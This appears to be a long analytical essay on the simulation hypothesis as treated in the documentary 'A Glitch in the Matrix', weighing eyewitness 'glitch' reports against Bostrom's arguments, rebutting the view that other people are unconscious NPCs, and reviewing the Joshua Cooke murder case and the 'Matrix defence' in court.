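The number of people who report the same thing would make this better evidence than one man's lucky escape if they had made their mistakes independently. A hundred people who misremembered a name at random would produce many different names. But people who share a language and a culture also share expectations, which can lead them to the same mistake. Surnames ending in "-stein" are much more familiar than surnames ending in "-stain", and "jiffy" is an ordinary word. David Guy Levy, who made a feature film about the effect, told The Austin Chronicle that he remembered the study guides he had used throughout high school as CliffNotes. The name is CliffsNotes, with an "s" that is easy to miss in speech.

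All three errors replace something odd with something more usual, which is what faulty memory would produce. Simulators could have edited the world to create the same differences, but there is no reason to expect them to change familiar spellings into strange ones so often, or to edit only brand names and picture books. The shared memories are therefore more likely if people are misremembering than if the world was edited.

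The Ringer's article pointed out that one person with a false memory of Mandela's death might make no difference, but hundreds who find one another online can become a community. Each new member looks like another witness, though many may have joined because someone else's account reminded them of the error.

### Bostrom's reply, and a reply to him

Bostrom argues that we should expect to hear reports of glitches even if nobody is simulating us. People hallucinate, misremember, misread what they see, deceive themselves and occasionally lie. He says that even if we are in a simulation, these failings are still the most plausible explanation of the reports.

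Bostrom argues that anyone able to simulate conscious human beings would have to be extremely advanced. Such simulators could avoid faults, stop small ones from having visible effects, or edit the memory of anyone who noticed. He observes that our brains already do something similar, since they usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, even when the dream is full of impossible things.

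If simulators remove the real glitches and leave human error alone, people in simulated and unsimulated worlds will report false glitches at about the same rate, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule will be very close to 1.

The eyewitnesses could reasonably reply that Bostrom assumes the simulators are careful and want to remain hidden, and that technical ability guarantees neither. The simulators might be careless, as many skilled programmers are, or might not mind a few errors in a simulation that takes few resources to run. They might even want us to notice the errors. LeVine's game designers, who tilt the odds to make life exciting, have no obvious reason to hide this.

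Simulators who wanted to be noticed could provide much stronger evidence than an orange fish. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of someone with a message that they live in a computer simulation and a link for more information. One person's report of such a window would still be weak evidence, because people hallucinate. If everyone on Earth saw it at the same moment and cameras recorded it, there would be little room for doubt.

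Careless simulators should leave some faults that many people can see and instruments can record, not only faults in private experience and childhood memories. A believer can reply that the simulators remove any fault a camera might catch. But simulators who do that are careful, so Bostrom's explanation of the remaining reports applies again.

The eyewitnesses could keep adjusting the simulators' habits to fit whatever happens, but no event can support a theory that would fit any event. Ascher told Simonini he had heard one theory that the pandemic showed something going terribly wrong in the simulation, and another that it was the simulation's whole purpose. Somebody else had suggested that lockdown gave the creators a chance to alter the world while nobody was looking. Under that last theory, even an absence of visible changes would be expected.

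Unlike the eyewitnesses, some physicists have said beforehand what they would count as a sign of a simulation. Bostrom discusses a 2014 paper by Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage, who asked what we would observe if simulators computed space and time on a regular grid. The grid might make the highest-energy cosmic rays arrive unevenly from different directions. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use so crude a method, and thinks they could probably fake the readings anyway, so finding no such pattern would tell us little. He also thinks it might be wiser not to run a test that could succeed, because the simulators might lose interest in a world that had discovered them and shut it down.

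Bostrom takes one personal argument more seriously. Someone as prominent as Elon Musk might wonder how, out of billions of people, he came to be in such an extraordinary position. If simulators are especially interested in world-historical figures and simulate them more often than other people, then a large share of the experiences of being such a person would occur in simulations, and Musk would have an additional reason to think he is in one. Bostrom calls this reasoning murky and offers it only conditionally. It has the same structure as LeVine's argument, with a better account of why simulators would care. But it applies only to people of exceptional historical importance, so surviving a drunken car crash would not be enough to qualify someone.

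### Simulation belief as religion

Ascher told Lane he was surprised that almost every conversation he had about simulation theory turned to religion. He has called the theory "an alternate creation myth" and told MEL Magazine that it resembles the belief that heaven is the real world and this one is a little training area where people prove themselves. He also understands why someone would prefer the world to be a video game or a science experiment rather than a random series of chemical reactions, because it is reassuring to think that somebody is in charge.

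Several of the eyewitnesses connect simulation theory with religion. Gude compares the Pearly Gates, where the dead look back over their lives, to a debriefing after a simulation. He attributes the theory's popularity to the decline of organised religion, though Ascher thought that Gude, who had left his family's tradition, was really talking about himself. Orion imagines simulation theory as part of a future religion. Davis sees similarities to much older religious ideas, and Simonini raised the Hindu notion of maya, the idea that the world we perceive is an illusion. The Austin Chronicle placed the theory last in a sequence in which people once pictured gods as hunters, then as a divine architect, and now as a programmer.

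The belief can meet a need and still be true, but the need affects how much coincidences count as evidence. If loneliness or a lost faith leads people to look for a designer, some of them will read their coincidences as messages even in a world without a designer. Pothast says in the film that loneliness, isolation and trauma strongly affect the realities people construct. Marceau suggests a more cheerful motive: it is flattering to think a vast intelligence spent its computing power on "our little homes" and "our little lives".

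The reviewer for Religion Dispatches called the question of who is right about reality an old and boring problem in religious studies, and preferred to ask what the theory does for the people who believe it. That is a good question, but the eyewitnesses think they have discovered a fact, so for them it cannot replace the question of whether the theory is true.

Bostrom accepts part of the comparison between simulators and God. Simulators would have created our world, could watch everything in it and could override its natural laws. They could give us an afterlife in another simulation, and might reward good behaviour. He recalls a lifelong atheist who called the simulation argument the best case for God he had ever heard and immediately became an agnostic.

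Although Bostrom likens the simulators to gods, he thinks they would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own universe, and neither all-knowing nor all-powerful in the strict sense. The hypothesis does not imply that they are good. It also leaves open who created the simulators, and Bostrom allows that the answer might be an infinite God of the traditional kind.

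## Whether other people matter in a simulated world, and the Joshua Cooke case

Ascher told Uproxx that "the first fork in the road" for a believer is what the simulation hypothesis means about other people. Either everyone is in the same position, like the people in pods in *The Matrix*, or the believer is the only real person and everyone else is an NPC, a character that the program controls. The first view leaves ordinary morality more or less as it was. The second invites a dangerous piece of reasoning:

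1. The world is simulated.
2. Therefore other people have no experiences.
3. Therefore harming them does not count.

### From a simulated world to empty people

The second claim does not follow from the first. Bostrom's argument works only if simulated people are conscious, since otherwise you could not be one of them. A believer who relies on his argument for the first claim therefore can't use it to reach the second.

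Bostrom also suggests that advanced civilisations might come to regard ancestor-simulations as wrong because of the suffering of their inhabitants. He doubts, though, that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to think it good that our own exists. Both points depend on simulated people being able to feel.

The believer's own case supports the same conclusion without relying on Bostrom. If he is simulated and conscious, then being simulated does not prevent consciousness, so he needs some other reason to think his neighbours lack it. He might say that he has a body outside the simulation, like a person playing a video game, while his neighbours are only software. This is coherent, but it is a version of solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, and the claim that the world is simulated does not support it.

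David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, has a well-known argument that a program could be conscious. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same work, so that the person behaves normally throughout. If the person's consciousness were lost in the process, it would have to either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person sincerely reported that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both implausible. Someone who shares Anil Seth's view of consciousness can reply that no chip could do everything a living neuron does, so the replacement could never be completed. This dispute is about programs in general, so it gives a simulated person no reason to think that he is conscious and his neighbors are not.

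The third step also requires more certainty than a believer is likely to have. If he is 90 per cent sure that the figure in front of him is an NPC with no consciousness, there is still a one in ten chance that he would be injuring a conscious person. Nobody would think it acceptable to shoot at a shop-window dummy if there were the same chance that it was a shopper.

### Shadow-people

Bostrom allows for simulations that include only a small group of people or a single mind. Everyone else would be shadow-people, simulated only in enough detail to convince the fully simulated ones. He is not sure such people are possible, because anything that behaved exactly like a human might have to be conscious.

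He points out that you should think you are in a selective simulation only if you think selective simulations greatly outnumber complete ones. An ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion people, while what he calls a "me-simulation" contains one. For most simulated people to be in me-simulations, there would have to be about 100 billion of them for every ancestor-simulation. If there were only a million, about one simulated person in 100,000 would be in one.

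This is a useful answer to someone who feels like the centre of the universe, but the ratio makes me-simulations sound harder to produce than they might be. If brains take up nearly all the computing power and shadow-people need almost none, simulating 100 billion minds separately takes about as much as simulating them together. Simulators who divided their computers equally between the two kinds of simulation would then produce roughly as many people who are alone as people who have company. If the shadow-people around each mind needed as much computing power as nine more minds, about one simulated person in 11 would be alone. Nobody knows how much shadow-people would need, so Bostrom's sum shows what believers have to assume but does not rule the assumption out.

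Bostrom suggests that prominent people such as Musk have an extra reason to suspect they are in a simulation. His suggestion depends on partial simulations, in which most other people are extras. In his FAQ, Bostrom says simulators might run the extras only when they interact with the important people, or might generate their behaviour with methods that need less computing power and do not produce conscious experience.

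The difference matters to how a celebrity should behave. In the first case, a waiter might be conscious only while the celebrity is in the restaurant, so the waiter would suffer if the celebrity shouted at him. Only the second case gives the celebrity any excuse for shouting, and he can't find out which case he is in. An ordinary person has even less of an excuse, because by Bostrom's reasoning, partial simulations explain a famous life better than an obscure one.

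The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2001 paper, "How to Live in a Simulation", that people who might be simulated should, other things being equal, care less about others, live more for today, try to be entertaining, and try to keep the famous people around them happy. In her conversation with Ascher, Lane recalled a similar idea from one of the film's eyewitnesses, a man who tries to keep "the player" interested in him.

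Bostrom replies that Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them. He recommends "brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to other people and animals". In 2003 he had also suggested a selfish reason for kindness. If nobody can be sure of living at the bottom level of reality, then everybody, including the simulators, has to consider that someone at a lower level may reward or punish them. But we don't know what the simulators would reward. Hanson's simulators want to be entertained, and a cruel person may entertain them more than a kind one. The chance that other people can suffer is a stronger reason for kindness, because it does not depend on guessing what the simulators want.

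### Whether a simulated life is a real one

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers rejects the idea that simulated people's lives matter less because their world is fake, which a believer might hold even while granting that these people have experiences. He puts the chance that we are in a simulation at 25 per cent or more. If we are in one, he argues, tables and trees are ultimately made of bits, much as physicists found that they are made of atoms. They would still exist, and most of our ordinary beliefs would remain true. Chalmers restated his conclusion in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024) that the objects around us would be real and that we could live a good life among them.

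Ascher arrived at a similar view while making the film. He told BFI that if we and everyone we know are born and die in this world, "surely it isn't really a simulation?" He told MEL Magazine that the unfortunate gladiators of *Fortnite* have "a real life as far as it goes". The second remark is too strong for today's game characters, since there is no good reason to think they experience anything. It would apply to a character that did have experiences, because the arena would be its only world.

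Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, objects that Chalmers is too cheerful. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024), he argues that anyone who thinks we are in a simulation should give a significant probability to its being small or brief. If it started this morning, with everyone's memories already in place, your grandparents may never have lived. If it covers only one city, your friends abroad may not exist. He also argues that the evils of a simulated world would seem to reflect the cruelty or callousness of whoever made it.

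This is a good objection to the claim that life in a simulation would be about as good as life outside, but it doesn't support the view that other people are disposable. Schwitzgebel can accuse the simulators of cruelty only because he takes simulated suffering to be real. He gives us reason to doubt whether some distant people exist, but the person across the table would still matter if conscious.

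### What the film's speakers say about other people

Some of the eyewitnesses have voiced the more dangerous view, that some people may not be real. Religion Dispatches reports that Brother Læo Mystwood holds this view. He says real players are made of code too, but can program themselves and, to some extent, their surroundings. Everyone else, in his account, is superficial programming that provides entertainment, challenge and background, and vanishes to save processing power once the players have moved on. Nicole Veneto noted in a film review for The Arts Fuse that one interviewee doubts that the world contains seven billion people. Another wonders whether people freeze with their arms stretched out, like broken game characters, when nobody is paying attention to them.

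Mystwood at least avoids the mistake of thinking that code cannot be conscious, since he counts himself as code. But he needs a way to tell players from background characters, and the behaviour he mentions won't provide one, because a shy person, a tired shop assistant and an NPC might all give the same short answers.

Other eyewitnesses are more modest or more worried. In a passage that Ascher thought he had cut, one of them speculated that the simulation might exist so that a rich man in Korea could perfect his golf game. North Americans, including the speaker, would then be there only to make the wind blow correctly in Korea. Paul Gude recalls an uncle who said that if none of this is real, he could go around the neighbourhood shooting people. The uncle was arguing that violence in a simulated world is harmless, but he left out the question of whether the neighbours can feel anything.

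Gude came to wonder whether people had looked robotic to him because of a fault in his own brain. The Daily Grail quotes him as saying that he is now "finally able to deal with people as human beings". He jokes that if people are simulated, they are getting better and easier to relate to. His account suggests that difficulty understanding other people can come first, and that simulation theory comes later as an explanation. If so, arguing someone out of the theory might not change how they see other people.

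Emily Pothast gives the film's clearest warning. She says that someone who sees life as a shooting game will treat reality as full of "dispensable bodies", and she calls the idea of seeing what nobody else can "such a school shooter fantasy". While the eyewitnesses describe people as NPCs, Ascher plays video game footage of players slaughtering bystanders. Pothast compares such footage with the video a gunman streamed of his 2019 massacre in New Zealand.

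The comparison accurately describes how the video looks, but it is weaker as evidence about simulation belief. The gunman was a white supremacist who attacked two mosques, and he did not need to believe the world was a computer program to regard Muslims as less than human. Pothast argues more broadly, and Ascher agrees, that people have always dehumanized others. Ascher describes a customer who abuses a waiter as if he were an obstacle in a game, and he calls the NPC a strange new version of the thinking behind racism, sexism and homophobia. This is plausible, but it also means that people who would have despised others anyway may be taking a new vocabulary from simulation theory.

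### What the courts heard about Joshua Cooke

Cooke is the documentary's main example of the danger. He was 19 when he shot his adoptive parents, Paul and Margaret Cooke, at their home in Oakton, Virginia, on 17 February 2003 and then called the police. Connection Newspapers' *Matrix Blamed in Murders* (2003) describes a motion that his lawyer, Rachel Fierro, filed on 18 April. She wrote that during the killings he had a "bona fide belief" that he was inside the artificial world of *The Matrix*, and that he therefore could not tell right from wrong. She cited the *Matrix* poster on his bedroom wall, his black clothes like the hero's and a shotgun similar to one in the film.

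These things show that Cooke was obsessed with the film, but not that he believed he was inside it. The defence filed the motion to get the court to appoint a psychiatric expert, so it set out what the defence hoped to establish. Fierro also described the film's characters as shooting one another "without consequence for their actions". This is wrong, because in *The Matrix* someone who dies in the artificial world also dies in the real one. Even a man who sincerely thought he was in that story would have had reason to believe he was killing real people.

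No court decided whether Cooke held the belief. He pleaded guilty on 24 June. According to Connection Newspapers' *No More Matrix Defense for Cooke* (2003), one of his lawyers said that Cooke had always wanted to take responsibility, and that competent counsel had to explore every possible defence. On 1 October Judge Kathleen MacKay sentenced him to 40 years, made up of two concurrent 32-year terms plus eight years for using a firearm.

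Cooke's mental state was disputed at his sentencing hearing, according to Connection Newspapers' *Matrix Defendant Sentenced to 40 Years* (2003). David Shostak, a defence expert who had met Cooke twice, diagnosed "simple schizophrenia". The prosecutor, Robert Horan, brought every edition of the American psychiatric manual to court to show that this diagnosis appeared in the 1968 edition but in none since 1980. Fierro said that Cooke's biological mother and brother had paranoid schizophrenia. Horan accepted that Cooke had "definite mental health problems", but argued that he had known what he was doing, because he had told the emergency operator that he would be unarmed and expected the death penalty.

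The defence also claimed that Cooke's adoptive parents had abused him. His sister Tiffany, who was adopted with him, denied this in a letter that Horan read to the court. She wrote that the family had disagreements but did not express them with violence. Ten years later, in CNN's *Inside the Mind of a Killer* (2013), Cooke told Piers Morgan that his mother had often beaten both children, and that his sister had confirmed this to the Washington Post. If she did, her two accounts conflict, and it remains uncertain whether the abuse happened.

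In 2013, Cooke described his beliefs in weaker terms than his lawyer had. He said that the killings reminded him of *The Matrix* and of his video games, and that it "almost" felt as though he was in a game. He had watched the film hundreds of times and imagined himself shooting people who had hurt him. He also spoke of bullying, rejection, hatred, a wish to die and his admiration for the Columbine school killers, who inspired his black trench coat as much as the film's hero did. He blamed only himself. His account is imperfect evidence too, because he was trying to explain a crime ten years afterwards. Xavier Amador, a forensic psychologist on the programme, thought that Cooke was being candid but was piecing together a story about something he did not really understand.

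### How often the Matrix defence has worked

Ascher became interested in Cooke because of the Matrix defence, an insanity plea based on the defendant's belief that the world was simulated. He told Uproxx he thought at least half a dozen people had used it, and told MEL Magazine "maybe six to 12". Accounts of the defence regularly include four cases, which are less alike than the name suggests.

Tonda Lynn Ansley of Ohio is the clearest example of a successful insanity defense involving *The Matrix*. She shot her landlady, a professor, and told detectives that in *The Matrix* "they commit a lot of crimes" and "you think it's a bad dream". Taipei Times (2003) reported that she also spoke of dreams that had turned out not to be dreams. In May 2003 a court found her not guilty by reason of insanity, after three psychologists concluded that she was too ill to be held responsible. Vadim Mieseges,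 who killed his landlady in San Francisco, also cited *The Matrix* when explaining himself to police. A court declared him mentally incompetent to stand trial. The court was judging whether he could take part in a trial, not whether he had been insane at the time of the killing.

Cooke's lawyers dropped the defence. Lee Boyd Malvo, one of two men whose sniper attacks killed ten people around Washington in October 2002, did plead insanity. According to The Washington Times (2003), a forensic social worker testified that Malvo identified with the hero of *The Matrix* because he saw the attacks as a revolt against a racist system, which does not require believing that the world is a simulation. The jury rejected the plea and convicted him, and he received life without parole. Cassel (2003) explained in *The Strategy Behind Raising a Weak Insanity Defense in the Malvo Case* that Malvo's lawyers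 may have had good reason to present thin evidence of insanity, because it might help him avoid a death sentence.

Only one of the four won an insanity verdict, and the film did not persuade the court. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Matrix' made me do it* found no expert who could name a defendant who had convinced a court that a film excused a crime. Lawyers cite films, usually alongside much other evidence, to show that a client has lost touch with reality. The prosecutor in Ansley's case said that "a rational soul" does not let a film suggest killing somebody. These cases therefore reveal very little about how believing in a simulation affects people who are not seriously ill.

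### Whether the film should have used the case

Ascher does not claim that *The Matrix* caused the murders. He told MEL Magazine that the headline "The Matrix Made Me Do It" would be a great simplification, and that watching the film was "one thing out of 20" that happened to Cooke. The film may have given the crime "a skin" or "a style", and in other circumstances *Star Wars* or Batman might have done the same. Horan made a similar point in court, telling the judge that perhaps a million people had seen *The Matrix* and three had committed crimes. James Alan Fox, a criminologist who appeared with Amador, thought Cooke's games were a symptom of his loneliness.

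But the film makes the connection look stronger than Ascher does in interviews. It places Cooke's story after the discussion of NPCs, as though he had acted on that idea. The introduction to Lane's interview makes the same link, saying that Cooke acted on his doubts that his family was real, and Ascher's interviewer at Uproxx said that Cooke killed his parents because he thought they weren't real. Cooke did not say that to Morgan, and his lawyer's motion claimed only that he thought he was living in the Matrix. Veneto complained that the film "bungles" Cooke's story by leaving his illness and the alleged abuse until the very end.

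Ascher also left out how Cooke got the gun. He told Uproxx that he had room for either the purchase or a scene in which Cooke's father confronts him about his internet searches, and that he found the confrontation more dramatic. Cooke, who bought the gun at a sporting-goods shop, had told Ascher that buying it was the easiest thing in the world and that he would not have done anything without it.

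Bradley Gibson, in Film Threat's *A Glitch in the Matrix* (2021), called the segment "sensationalist, unnecessary" and thought Ascher could have cut the whole ten minutes. He stated as a "fact check" that the real cause was schizophrenia, probably brought on by horrific abuse, but the lawyers disputed both points in court. The Religion Dispatches reviewer raised a deeper objection, that the film was a new version of an old story in which bad religion and bad media make people bad, and argued that a film about abuse should ask better questions about abuse.

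Ascher included Cooke to draw attention to the dangers of believing the world is simulated and to hear from someone who had lived through them. Cooke had his own reasons to take part, since he has written a book about his experience and tries to stop troubled young people from repeating what he did. Ascher told MEL Magazine that he spent a "gigantic amount of time" editing the interview because he could see how easily people might misinterpret it.

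These are good reasons to listen to Cooke, but they do not make him a good example of where simulation theory leads. Gude's uncle and Mystwood's background people are better evidence of that danger, because they show people drawing the conclusion from the theory itself. Ascher told Uproxx he had not wanted a lawyer to explain the Matrix defence in a "dry, impersonal way", but a lawyer could have quickly told viewers that Cooke's defence had dropped the plea and that no court had found he believed it.
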